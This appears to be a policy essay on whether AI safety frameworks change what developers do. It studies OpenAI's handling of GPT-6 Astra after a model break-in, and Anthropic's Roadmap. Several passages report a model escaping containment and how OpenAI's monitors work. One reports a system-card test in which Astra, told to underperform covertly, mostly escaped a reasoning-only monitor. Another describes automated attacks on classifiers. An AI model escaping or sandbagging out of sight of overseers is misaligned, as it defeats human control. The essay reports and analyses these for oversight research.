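OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

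Astra was not involved in the break-in. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

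OpenAI wrote on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for the new controls.

The new monitoring was also expensive. A classifier checks the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. It passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

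OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing it monitors. If a training run needs 1,000 chips to generate Astra's answers, monitoring those answers takes about 200 more. The share of OpenAI's total computing must be smaller than the "fifth of the machine" Constantin described, because the estimate covers only the inference (running a finished or partly trained model) that the company monitors.

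OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and declared four days later that Astra had met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in the model's training data. The company so built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws while working on it. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

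OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement and two days after the second. Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the release as a phased rollout. At first, people could use the model for defensive work such as reviewing code, but not for creating attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got its advanced cyber capabilities, and vetted users in a programme called Daybreak were to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate security work.

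OpenAI expanded Astra's uses fairly quickly. By the end of September it had built always-on agents on the model, and on 5 November it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find exploitable flaws for security researchers while staying within the limits they set.

### What the framework required at Critical

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

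The framework set four main requirements for such a model:

- OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.
- During development, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI must also add safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical.
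- These safeguards must work against malicious people inside or outside the company, and against a model that acts harmfully on its own.
- Safeguards must also sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI deploys the model, and the company must publish information about its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for deploying.

The framework listed security controls for High, the lower threshold, and gave examples of other safeguards for that level, but it had no standard for Critical. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the April 2025 version was still in force when Astra did. The missing standard was much like the promises in Anthropic's first policy that Mowshowitz had compared to IOUs.

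It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI met the first requirement. The company paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls, and let other Astra training and evaluations continue. It may have treated those controls as its Critical standard, in which case the halt could end once they were in place. It may also have thought that the duty to halt began only when it confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. But if the duty already applied on 7 August and OpenAI had not specified a Critical standard by then, it should have stopped all development of Astra until it had one. In its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI did not identify a Critical standard or explain how it had applied this requirement.

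The second requirement is hard to check for a different reason. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the April 2025 text, the sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an experiment in which testers told the model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide what it was doing. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

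Other results were better. When testers told Astra to attack a decoy target, a monitor that could also see its actions caught every successful attack. In a test without such instructions, Astra never attacked the decoys, while Sol, with its usual protections off, tried to in 56 percent of cases.

OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient overall. Someone else could disagree based on the same results, and the framework sets no level of risk or detection rate that would settle the disagreement. As in the 2023 version, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

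### Which of OpenAI's measures the framework called for

The table sorts the main measures by how they relate to the April 2025 text. "Beyond" means OpenAI went further than a provision required, and "unrelated" means no provision called for the measure when OpenAI took it.

| Measure | Relation to the framework | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter isolation, encryption and access controls for Astra | Required | A Critical model needs safeguards during development, though OpenAI chose which ones |
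| Pausing Astra work that lacked these controls | Required | The framework may even have called for a wider halt |
| Monitoring Astra's use of tools inside the company | Required in some form | Safeguards at Critical must also work against a misaligned model |
| Stronger protections against misuse before release | Required | OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment |
| Limiting advanced cyber work to selected users | Required in some form | Trusted access is one of several safeguards OpenAI could choose |
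| Announcing the possible threshold on 7 August | Beyond | The duty to publish results applies to major deployments |
| Testing by government agencies and outside organisations | Beyond | OpenAI may decide whether outside testing is warranted |
| Monitoring training and tests of models at Sol's level | Beyond | At High, the framework requires misalignment safeguards only for large-scale internal deployment |
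| Stopping models that could run code or reach the internet | Unrelated | OpenAI did this immediately after the break-in |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Unrelated | It followed the break-in and covered more than Astra |
| Holding back the largest training run | Unrelated at first, then probably required | The hold followed the break-in, but the large runs were for future versions of Astra |

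The last row is mixed because OpenAI learned in August that Astra might be Critical. The company then had to expect that a more capable version might be too, and the framework requires additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the threshold.

It is also hard to tell whether some of the security work after the break-in implemented the framework or went beyond it. OpenAI tightened the isolation of research workloads, separated them further from the internet and reduced employees' and systems' standing access. The framework already required workload isolation, network controls and limited access for High models, and OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Part of this work may therefore have brought the company up to a standard it had adopted sixteen months earlier. However, OpenAI had written that standard mainly to keep adversaries away from its models, and in July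 a model got out.

A framework can also require a measure that the company already uses. OpenAI had restricted cyber capabilities to selected users well before Astra. In April, two days after Anthropic announced its restriction on Mythos Preview, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners and had already started a pilot programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. By June, only vetted companies and researchers could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Limiting access to Astra's cyber capabilities extended this practice to a more capable model.

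Monitoring customers' sessions was a bigger change. OpenAI adapted its internal system to check for misaligned behaviour whenever a customer's Astra used tools, which it said took a significant amount of computing. The monitor can stop long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, so some customers lose work.

### Which measures the threshold finding explains

The dates help to separate the effect of the finding about Astra from that of the break-in. Before the finding, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. After the finding, it extended monitoring to all inference with tools, for Astra alone. It also cited the finding as its reason for placing Astra workloads under its strictest security controls. The system card gives the same order of events, with strict controls after the break-in and stronger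 ones when Astra might be Critical.

The finding alone can therefore explain why OpenAI added monitoring of Astra, tightened security around it and paused Astra work that did not yet comply. It cannot explain why, in July, OpenAI stopped models that could reach the internet, because the company had not yet made the finding.

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning attracted more attention, but its connection with the framework is weaker. On 18 August, OpenAI cited the break-in and the Astra finding together as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September, it wrote more specifically that the pause came after the break-in and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported on 7 August that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. This fairly describes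 the measures specific to Astra, but the framework probably did not cause the two-week pause.

The finding also does not explain why OpenAI extended monitoring to more training and tests. Constantin reported that the model that escaped was unmonitored because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered riskier. The break-in would have given OpenAI an obvious reason to close this gap even if Astra had turned out to be harmless.

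The gap is also evidence about the framework's earlier effect, because OpenAI had classified models as High in cybersecurity since February without monitoring all tests of them. That same month, in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had interpreted its rule on misalignment safeguards narrowly. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes John Strand, who owns a security firm, as saying that AI companies had warned everyone else about the need for safeguards and then "didn't do it themselves".

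Even the measures that followed the Astra finding may not have depended on the framework. OpenAI's managers would have known from the test results that Astra could break into well-defended systems, and they had just dealt with a break-in by less capable models. They also applied the strictest security controls to all other cyber-related work, including work with models OpenAI had not designated Critical. This suggests they were worried about models' ability to hack, whether or not a threshold applied.

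OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from general release, so a broad release of Astra without strong safeguards would have looked reckless by comparison. The US government had also become involved in the release of advanced models. It temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's models in 2026, and in June Axios described the company as "in limbo" with the government. OpenAI did not mention a government order in its Astra announcements, but it could reasonably have expected one if it had released the model carelessly.

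Some of the measures for Astra may also have been legally required by August, although OpenAI did not present them that way. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it met Californian and European rules. It wrote that this document drew on relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also included practices going beyond the law.

The strongest argument for the framework is that it gave OpenAI a rule for acting before it was certain. The company had defined the dangerous capability in advance and had people testing for it. It announced that Astra might have reached the threshold the day after coming to that conclusion, and more than three weeks before confirming it. Without a definition, managers might have spent that time arguing about how worrying the results were. OpenAI compared its response with the safeguards it had prepared in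 2025 as its models approached High in biology. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, likewise called that episode a precedent for "the framework biting".

OpenAI also did not exploit the ambiguity in the definition of Critical. It described Astra in terms of the first condition, which concerns "many" hardened systems, although the expert-led attacks it reported on 1 September were on one browser and one operating system. The second condition does not require many targets, but it leaves open what counts as a new kind of attack. A company determined to avoid the label could have argued that Astra met neither condition. But by then accepting the label required little of OpenAI, because the safeguards were ready, the large training run had resumed, and the release was two days away. The announcement of 7 August is better evidence of restraint,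 because OpenAI still had to hold up work on a model it wanted to sell.

OpenAI also did not announce that it was relaxing its safeguards under the framework's competitor clause. Nick Mo, who runs another security firm, told Muncaster that models with freely available weights already had similar capabilities, and that restricting legitimate customers only made defence harder. If he was right, OpenAI might have had grounds to use the clause, but the clause requires rigorous confirmation, which Mo did not offer in his comments.

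The framework most plausibly affected the timing and form of the measures specific to Astra. The break-in better explains the two-week pause and the rules that OpenAI applied to its other models. After what happened in July, OpenAI might have protected Astra just as strictly without a framework, but it would have had less reason to act, or to tell the public, while it was still unsure.

### The promised rewrite

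On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin described this as a rewrite of a document that no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI gave two main reasons. First, developing and testing models internally becomes more dangerous as they become more capable, so it wanted one framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Second, it expected further progress to require a broader approach than the current text. It planned to involve outside organisations.

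OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. It assessed Astra against the April 2025 thresholds when it released the model in September.

By August, OpenAI was monitoring every training run and test in which a model at Sol's level used tools, which that text did not specifically require. The text did require a halt at Critical until OpenAI had specified a standard. OpenAI may not have met this requirement, because it had continued some Astra work without publicly identifying a standard.

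If OpenAI writes its August measures into the new version, the framework's requirements will become stricter but won't go beyond existing practice. The change could still be worthwhile, because monitoring at a cost of 20 percent is an obvious target for savings once memories of the break-in fade, and a written commitment would make it more awkward to cut. If OpenAI also replaces the duty to halt with permission to continue under strict controls, the new rule will be closer to what the company did with Astra but weaker than the old one.

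The rewrite also has to cover models more capable than Astra. Critical is the highest threshold in the current framework, and the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has specified a standard for that threshold. A later model could be far better at cyberattacks without triggering any requirement beyond the general duty to keep risk sufficiently low, and OpenAI itself judges whether risk is low enough.

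## Why the effect of a framework is hard to isolate

OpenAI's measures for Astra had two possible causes, a break-in and a test result. The company published enough dates for outsiders to link some of the measures to one or the other. Such detail is available for few cases, and even in this one the effect of the framework itself remained uncertain.

### The obstacles

Developers write their own frameworks, and they usually know what their engineers are already working on. A company that plans to have a misuse classifier ready by summer can safely promise one for autumn. When it delivers, its conduct matches its framework, but the earlier plan explains both the promise and the classifier. This makes frameworks look more effective than they are.

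Early action can make a framework's effect look smaller than it is. A developer that expects a model to reach a threshold next year may start building the safeguards now, as OpenAI did with its monitor for o3. By the time the requirement applies, the safeguards are already existing practice, and a researcher who looks for a change on that date will find none. Some of this work may start before the company publishes its framework, because the people drafting it know what it will require.

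Developers also copy each other's safeguards. Suppose one company develops a classifier because of its framework and publishes the method, and a competitor with no framework adopts it. The framework has improved safeguards at both companies, but a comparison between them would show no difference.

Companies also change so quickly that last year's practice is a poor baseline. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A safeguard that would have been excessive for older models may be an obvious precaution for newer ones, whether or not a framework requires it.

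Growth in revenue and staff causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer has 500 employees when it adopts a framework, and 25 of them work on security. Eighteen months later it has 2,000 employees, with 120 in security. The security team is almost five times as large, but its share of the staff has risen only from 5 to 6 percent. If the company would have kept the share at 5 percent without the framework, the team would still have grown to 100, so at most 20 of the 95 additional jobs can be due to the framework.

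Outsiders can rarely do this kind of calculation for a real company, because plans and budgets are secret. Companies have some good reasons to keep them secret. Attackers could use a list of planned security measures to see which ones are still missing, and competitors could learn from a budget what the company is working on.

### Comparing one developer before and after

The simplest study design compares a developer's safeguards before and after it adopts a framework. This comparison can show whether practice changed and roughly when, and it can disprove a developer's claim that a measure was new.

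Comparing a growing company's practices before and after it adopts a framework usually exaggerates the framework's effect, because the difference includes everything else that changed. But the comparison can also understate the effect, because work that staff started early, in anticipation of the framework, falls in the "before" period. It also shows no effect if the framework kept safeguards the same when competition would otherwise have led the company to cut them.

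Researchers can better isolate a framework's effect by comparing a practice it covers with one it does not. If a framework covers model weights but not customer data, and the developer's protection of weights improved much more, the company's growth alone is a less likely explanation. However, the developer may have moved engineers from protecting customer data to protecting weights, in which case the difference overstates how much the framework improved security overall.

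### Comparing developers with and without frameworks

Comparing developers with one another accounts better for changes that affect the whole industry, such as more capable models. But developers choose whether to adopt a framework, and those that do may already be more cautious. The same problem arises with the White House commitments, since the high scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum.

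An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose five of ten developers have frameworks. Four of those five adopt a certain safeguard, compared with one of the five without frameworks, so the adoption rates are 80 percent and 20 percent, a gap of 60 percentage points.

Now suppose a researcher finds that three of the four adopters with frameworks already had dated, written plans for the safeguard when they started work on their frameworks. If they would have followed those plans without a framework, three of the five developers with frameworks would have had the safeguard anyway. The frameworks can account for at most one developer in five, or 20 points. The other 40 points reflect a difference that already existed between the two groups. The effect could even be zero, because the fourth developer might have adopted the safeguard without a written plan.

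The 20-point limit holds only if all three companies would have kept to their plans without a framework. If one of them would have dropped the project under commercial pressure, its framework made a difference too, and the limit rises to 40 points.

Comparing developers that have frameworks with developers that don't can miss the frameworks' effect entirely if the second group copies the first. Suppose each group has five developers, and one in each would have adopted a particular safeguard even if no frameworks existed. The frameworks lead three more developers in the first group to adopt it, and three in the second group then copy them. Four developers in each group now have the safeguard, so the comparison shows no difference, although six of those eight developers have it because of the frameworks.

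| Scenario | Adopters with frameworks | Adopters without | Gap | Developers that adopted because of frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks lead three developers to adopt, and nobody copies | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60 points | 3 |
| Three developers already had plans and would have kept to them | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60 points | 0 or 1 |
| Frameworks lead three developers to adopt, and three others copy | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 points | 6 |

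Comparing companies that have a framework with companies that don't will overstate the framework's effect if cautious companies are the ones that adopt frameworks, and understate it if other companies copy the adopters. Both probably happen, and a researcher who sees only the gap between the two groups cannot tell which error is larger.

Ten developers is also a very small sample. If five safeguards were distributed among them at random, the group with frameworks would get at least four about 10% of the time. Comparing developers' actual biological safeguards is even harder, because the main developers without frameworks also tend to publish their models' weights.

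### A similar dispute about a treaty

Political scientists have argued over the same problem with much better data. Member states of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can choose to accept an obligation called Article VIII, which bars them from restricting payments for current international transactions. If an importer owes money abroad, for example, the government must let the importer obtain foreign currency to pay. States that accept the obligation cannot formally withdraw.

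Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, examined 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. She estimated how likely a government was to restrict payments in a given year, controlling for economic conditions such as growth, foreign reserves and the balance of payments, and for how long ago it had last imposed restrictions. A country that had not accepted the obligation had an 87 percent chance of restricting payments, compared with 69 percent for an otherwise similar country that had accepted it.

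The difference was largest, about 27 points, two years after a country's last restrictions, and had almost disappeared after six years. Simmons attributed the difference to governments having staked their reputation with investors on keeping the promise. She acknowledged that countries did not sign at random, but her model did not correct for this.

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) argued that the states that signed the treaty she studied were the ones that would have complied anyway. She compared measuring the treaty's effect to running a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy do not, researchers can learn little about whether it works by comparing the two groups.

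Von Stein found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually encouraged countries to lift their restrictions before urging them to sign.

Von Stein estimated three equations together to separate the two explanations. One predicted whether a state would sign, another whether a signatory would restrict payments, and the third whether a non-signatory would. The method accounted for unmeasured influences, such as a government's commitment to open markets, that could affect both signing and later conduct. The results suggested that the unmeasured factors that led states to sign also made them considerably less likely to restrict payments.

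After this correction, the obligation reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that the treaty mainly screened states, showing investors which governments were already committed to open payments.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. They also argued that a government might lift its restrictions early because it intends to sign, which would make the improvement before signing partly an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had considered this and thought it unlikely, partly because signatories had behaved differently from other states long before they signed.

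Simmons and Hopkins also argued that one variable made von Stein's estimates unreliable however much data she used, and that other statistical choices, such as how she handled time, explained most of the difference between her result and the original.

They then tried matching countries that signed with similar countries that did not, based on past restrictions and many other measures, including some meant to capture a government's political will to open its economy. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by about 24 percentage points, with a wide margin of error from 4 to 43 points. Matching also cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

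Researchers had three decades of data on 133 countries and still disagreed about whether the obligation had a lasting effect. The evidence on frameworks is much weaker. Only twelve AI developers have frameworks, the oldest is about three years old, and no organisation publishes yearly data on developers' safeguards as the IMF does on payment restrictions.

Von Stein's argument would apply to frameworks if developers improved their safeguards before adopting one and had long been more cautious than their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI partly fit this description, since both tested their models for dangerous uses before they had frameworks. Simmons and Hopkins's reply also applies, because some of the improvement may have come from preparing to adopt a framework.

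A framework could also screen developers by showing customers and governments which ones are cautious. It probably screens less well than Article VIII did, because the IMF generally expected countries to remove their restrictions before signing, whereas a company can publish a framework without first changing anything.

### Testimony, single decisions and revisions

Insiders can describe who argued for a safeguard, what the objections were and whether managers mentioned the framework, which statistics can't show. Karnofsky's account of the biological safeguards is valuable for such details. But people who worked on a framework may overstate its effect, people who left after a dispute may understate it, and even an impartial insider has to guess what the company would have done without the framework. Engineers who built a safeguard but had no part in writing the framework would make better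 witnesses, especially if an interviewer spoke to them separately.

Tracing a single decision relies on the order of events. It works best for ruling causes out, as with the steps OpenAI took before it made its finding about Astra. It works badly when two causes occur together and either would have been enough. If a test result alarms managers and also triggers a requirement, the dates cannot show whether the alarm or the requirement led them to act.

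Case studies of company decisions tend to exaggerate the effect of frameworks, because companies often cite their frameworks to justify decisions. Researchers also tend to choose dramatic cases, such as a model that a company delayed. They are unlikely to hear of a risky project that managers never proposed because they knew the framework would make it difficult, and missing such projects leads researchers to underestimate the framework's effect.

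Revision histories are the easiest evidence to get, at least for companies that keep old versions online. They show which commitments a company changed and how close each one was to taking effect. A company that weakens a requirement just before it applies probably expected it to be a burden, which suggests the requirement went beyond what the company wanted to do. But the revision also means the requirement never had its full effect.

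A framework's revision history records only its wording, so it can understate or overstate the framework's effect. It understates the effect if the company deletes a promise but keeps the safeguard, or if the promise had already led to useful work. For example, GovAI found Anthropic's commitment to pause in every version before February 2026, but the texts cannot show whether that commitment made anyone work faster. The history overstates the effect if the company keeps the wording but interprets it more loosely.

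### Anthropic's Roadmap as a test

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap avoids some of these problems because it states goals in advance, with target dates and often with how confident the company is of meeting them. It also includes a dated list of changes to the goals. Anthropic (2026) describes the roadmap as an attempt to create a forcing function for work that needs many departments to cooperate.

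Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) is an archive of goals that the company has completed or changed. Five of the goals it set on 19 February 2026 have since left the Roadmap in their original form:

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a red-teaming method at least as good as all outside participants in its reward programme combined | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed 6 October 2026 |
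| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed 29 March |
| Choose and begin one to three long-term security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Recorded as complete on 2 April |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Not stated | Recorded as complete on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, a statement of how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Moderate for keeping the Constitution up to date and checking training data; high for assessing behaviour, except moderate for the part that studies the model's internal workings | Retired 19 October, partly met |

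The red-teaming goal is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for ways past its biological weapons classifiers, and compared it with people who had attacked the same classifiers for rewards between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, while the reward programmes had run for weeks or months.

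Anthropic finished almost three months early, but this does not show that the Roadmap caused the work. When it set the goal, the company already had "a technical path in mind" that it believed should succeed. It had other reasons to build the system, since automated attacks are much faster than a reward programme and help engineers find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic's models also improved during the year, which probably made the automation easier.

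Karnofsky has explained that when Anthropic chose its goals, it asked whether the people who would do the work thought each one was feasible. This is a sensible way to plan, but it resembles the IMF encouraging countries to sign once they were ready. Goals chosen this way should have a high success rate even if publishing them makes no difference.

In any case, a single success would be weak evidence that publishing a goal helps. Suppose a project like this has a 50 percent chance of finishing on time if its goal stays internal, and that publishing the goal, if it helps, raises the chance to 70 percent. Someone who began with even odds that publishing helps should raise that estimate to only about 58 percent after one success.

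Other entries in the archive give more evidence about cause and effect. After finishing the report on data retention, Anthropic started a major project on the subject but decided against a public deadline. It thought "other internal processes" would be enough to push the work forward, so a deadline would not help. The company therefore expected the Roadmap to add little to that project.

The goal on Claude's Constitution is more ambiguous. Anthropic wrote at the start that its practices were "already fairly similar" to parts of the goal, so those parts mostly codified existing practice. But the goal also included a systematic check of a sample of training data. Anthropic ran this check, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. Since Anthropic didn't keep the check as a routine practice, it might never have started it without the goal. The check may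 therefore be better evidence than the red-teaming success that the Roadmap changed Anthropic's conduct, although it did little for safety.

One security project also shows how flexible the dates are. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on a broader security goal it considered more valuable. In October, it judged that it had broadly achieved the substance of the project, although it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original plan. A company that can move its deadlines and judge its own success can meet its goals more easily, so its record of meeting them is harder to interpret.

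Anthropic could make the Roadmap a much better test by choosing at random which projects to publish. Before its next update, it could list twenty safety projects, have staff estimate when each would be finished, then publish a random ten and keep the others internal. If it finished the published projects earlier, relative to the estimates, than the unpublished ones, publication would be the likely reason. This would come close to the controlled trial that von Stein lacked. However, twenty projects is a small sample, and managers might move staff from the unpublished projects to the published ones. Some security projects would also be too sensitive to include.

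Without a test like that, the results of Anthropic's next two goals, due on 1 January 2027, will be no easier to interpret. One goal is a system that can investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human help, and the other is a central record of its critical AI development work, which AI would search for threats.

### Records that would help

The most useful records are those a company made before it knew the outcome. For the red-teaming goal, an internal plan from January 2026 could be enough. If the plan scheduled the system for September, the Roadmap probably did not speed up the work. The Roadmap probably did speed it up if the plan scheduled the system for mid-2027 and managers assigned more engineers in the spring because of the public deadline.

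| Record | What it could show | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Project plans from before work on the framework began | Whether the company already intended to add the safeguard, and by when | The board, or outside evaluators working inside the company |
| Budget and hiring requests, with reasons | Whether the framework brought more money or staff | The board, or auditors with a broad enough remit |
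| Minutes of release decisions, including rejected options | Whether managers would have released a model sooner or with weaker safeguards | The board, or a court or public investigator with legal powers |
| Test results, with the dates on which managers saw them | Whether managers acted on the evidence before a requirement applied | External reviewers or government testers |
| Records of how safeguards performed over time | Whether a practice lapsed after the company dropped the requirement | Auditors, or outside evaluators working inside the company |

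Some people already have part of this access. Anthropic shows the unredacted Roadmap to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and has begun working with embedded evaluators. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The Carnegie report describes California's law as giving public bodies the means to verify companies' claims about risks and how well their practices work.

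An auditor who checks whether a company follows its framework has no particular reason to ask what the company would have done without one. Someone would have to add that question to the audit and ask for documents from before the framework existed. Companies might also write their plans differently if they expected auditors to compare them with a later framework. A company that wanted credit for its framework could leave a safeguard out of its earlier plans so that the framework appeared to add it.

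A developer could reduce that risk by giving an independent organisation a sealed copy of its ordinary working plans and budgets before drafting a framework, with permission to publish the relevant parts a few years later. It is too late to do this for most existing frameworks. OpenAI has already started to rewrite its framework, but it could still deposit its plans from before the July 2026 break-in.
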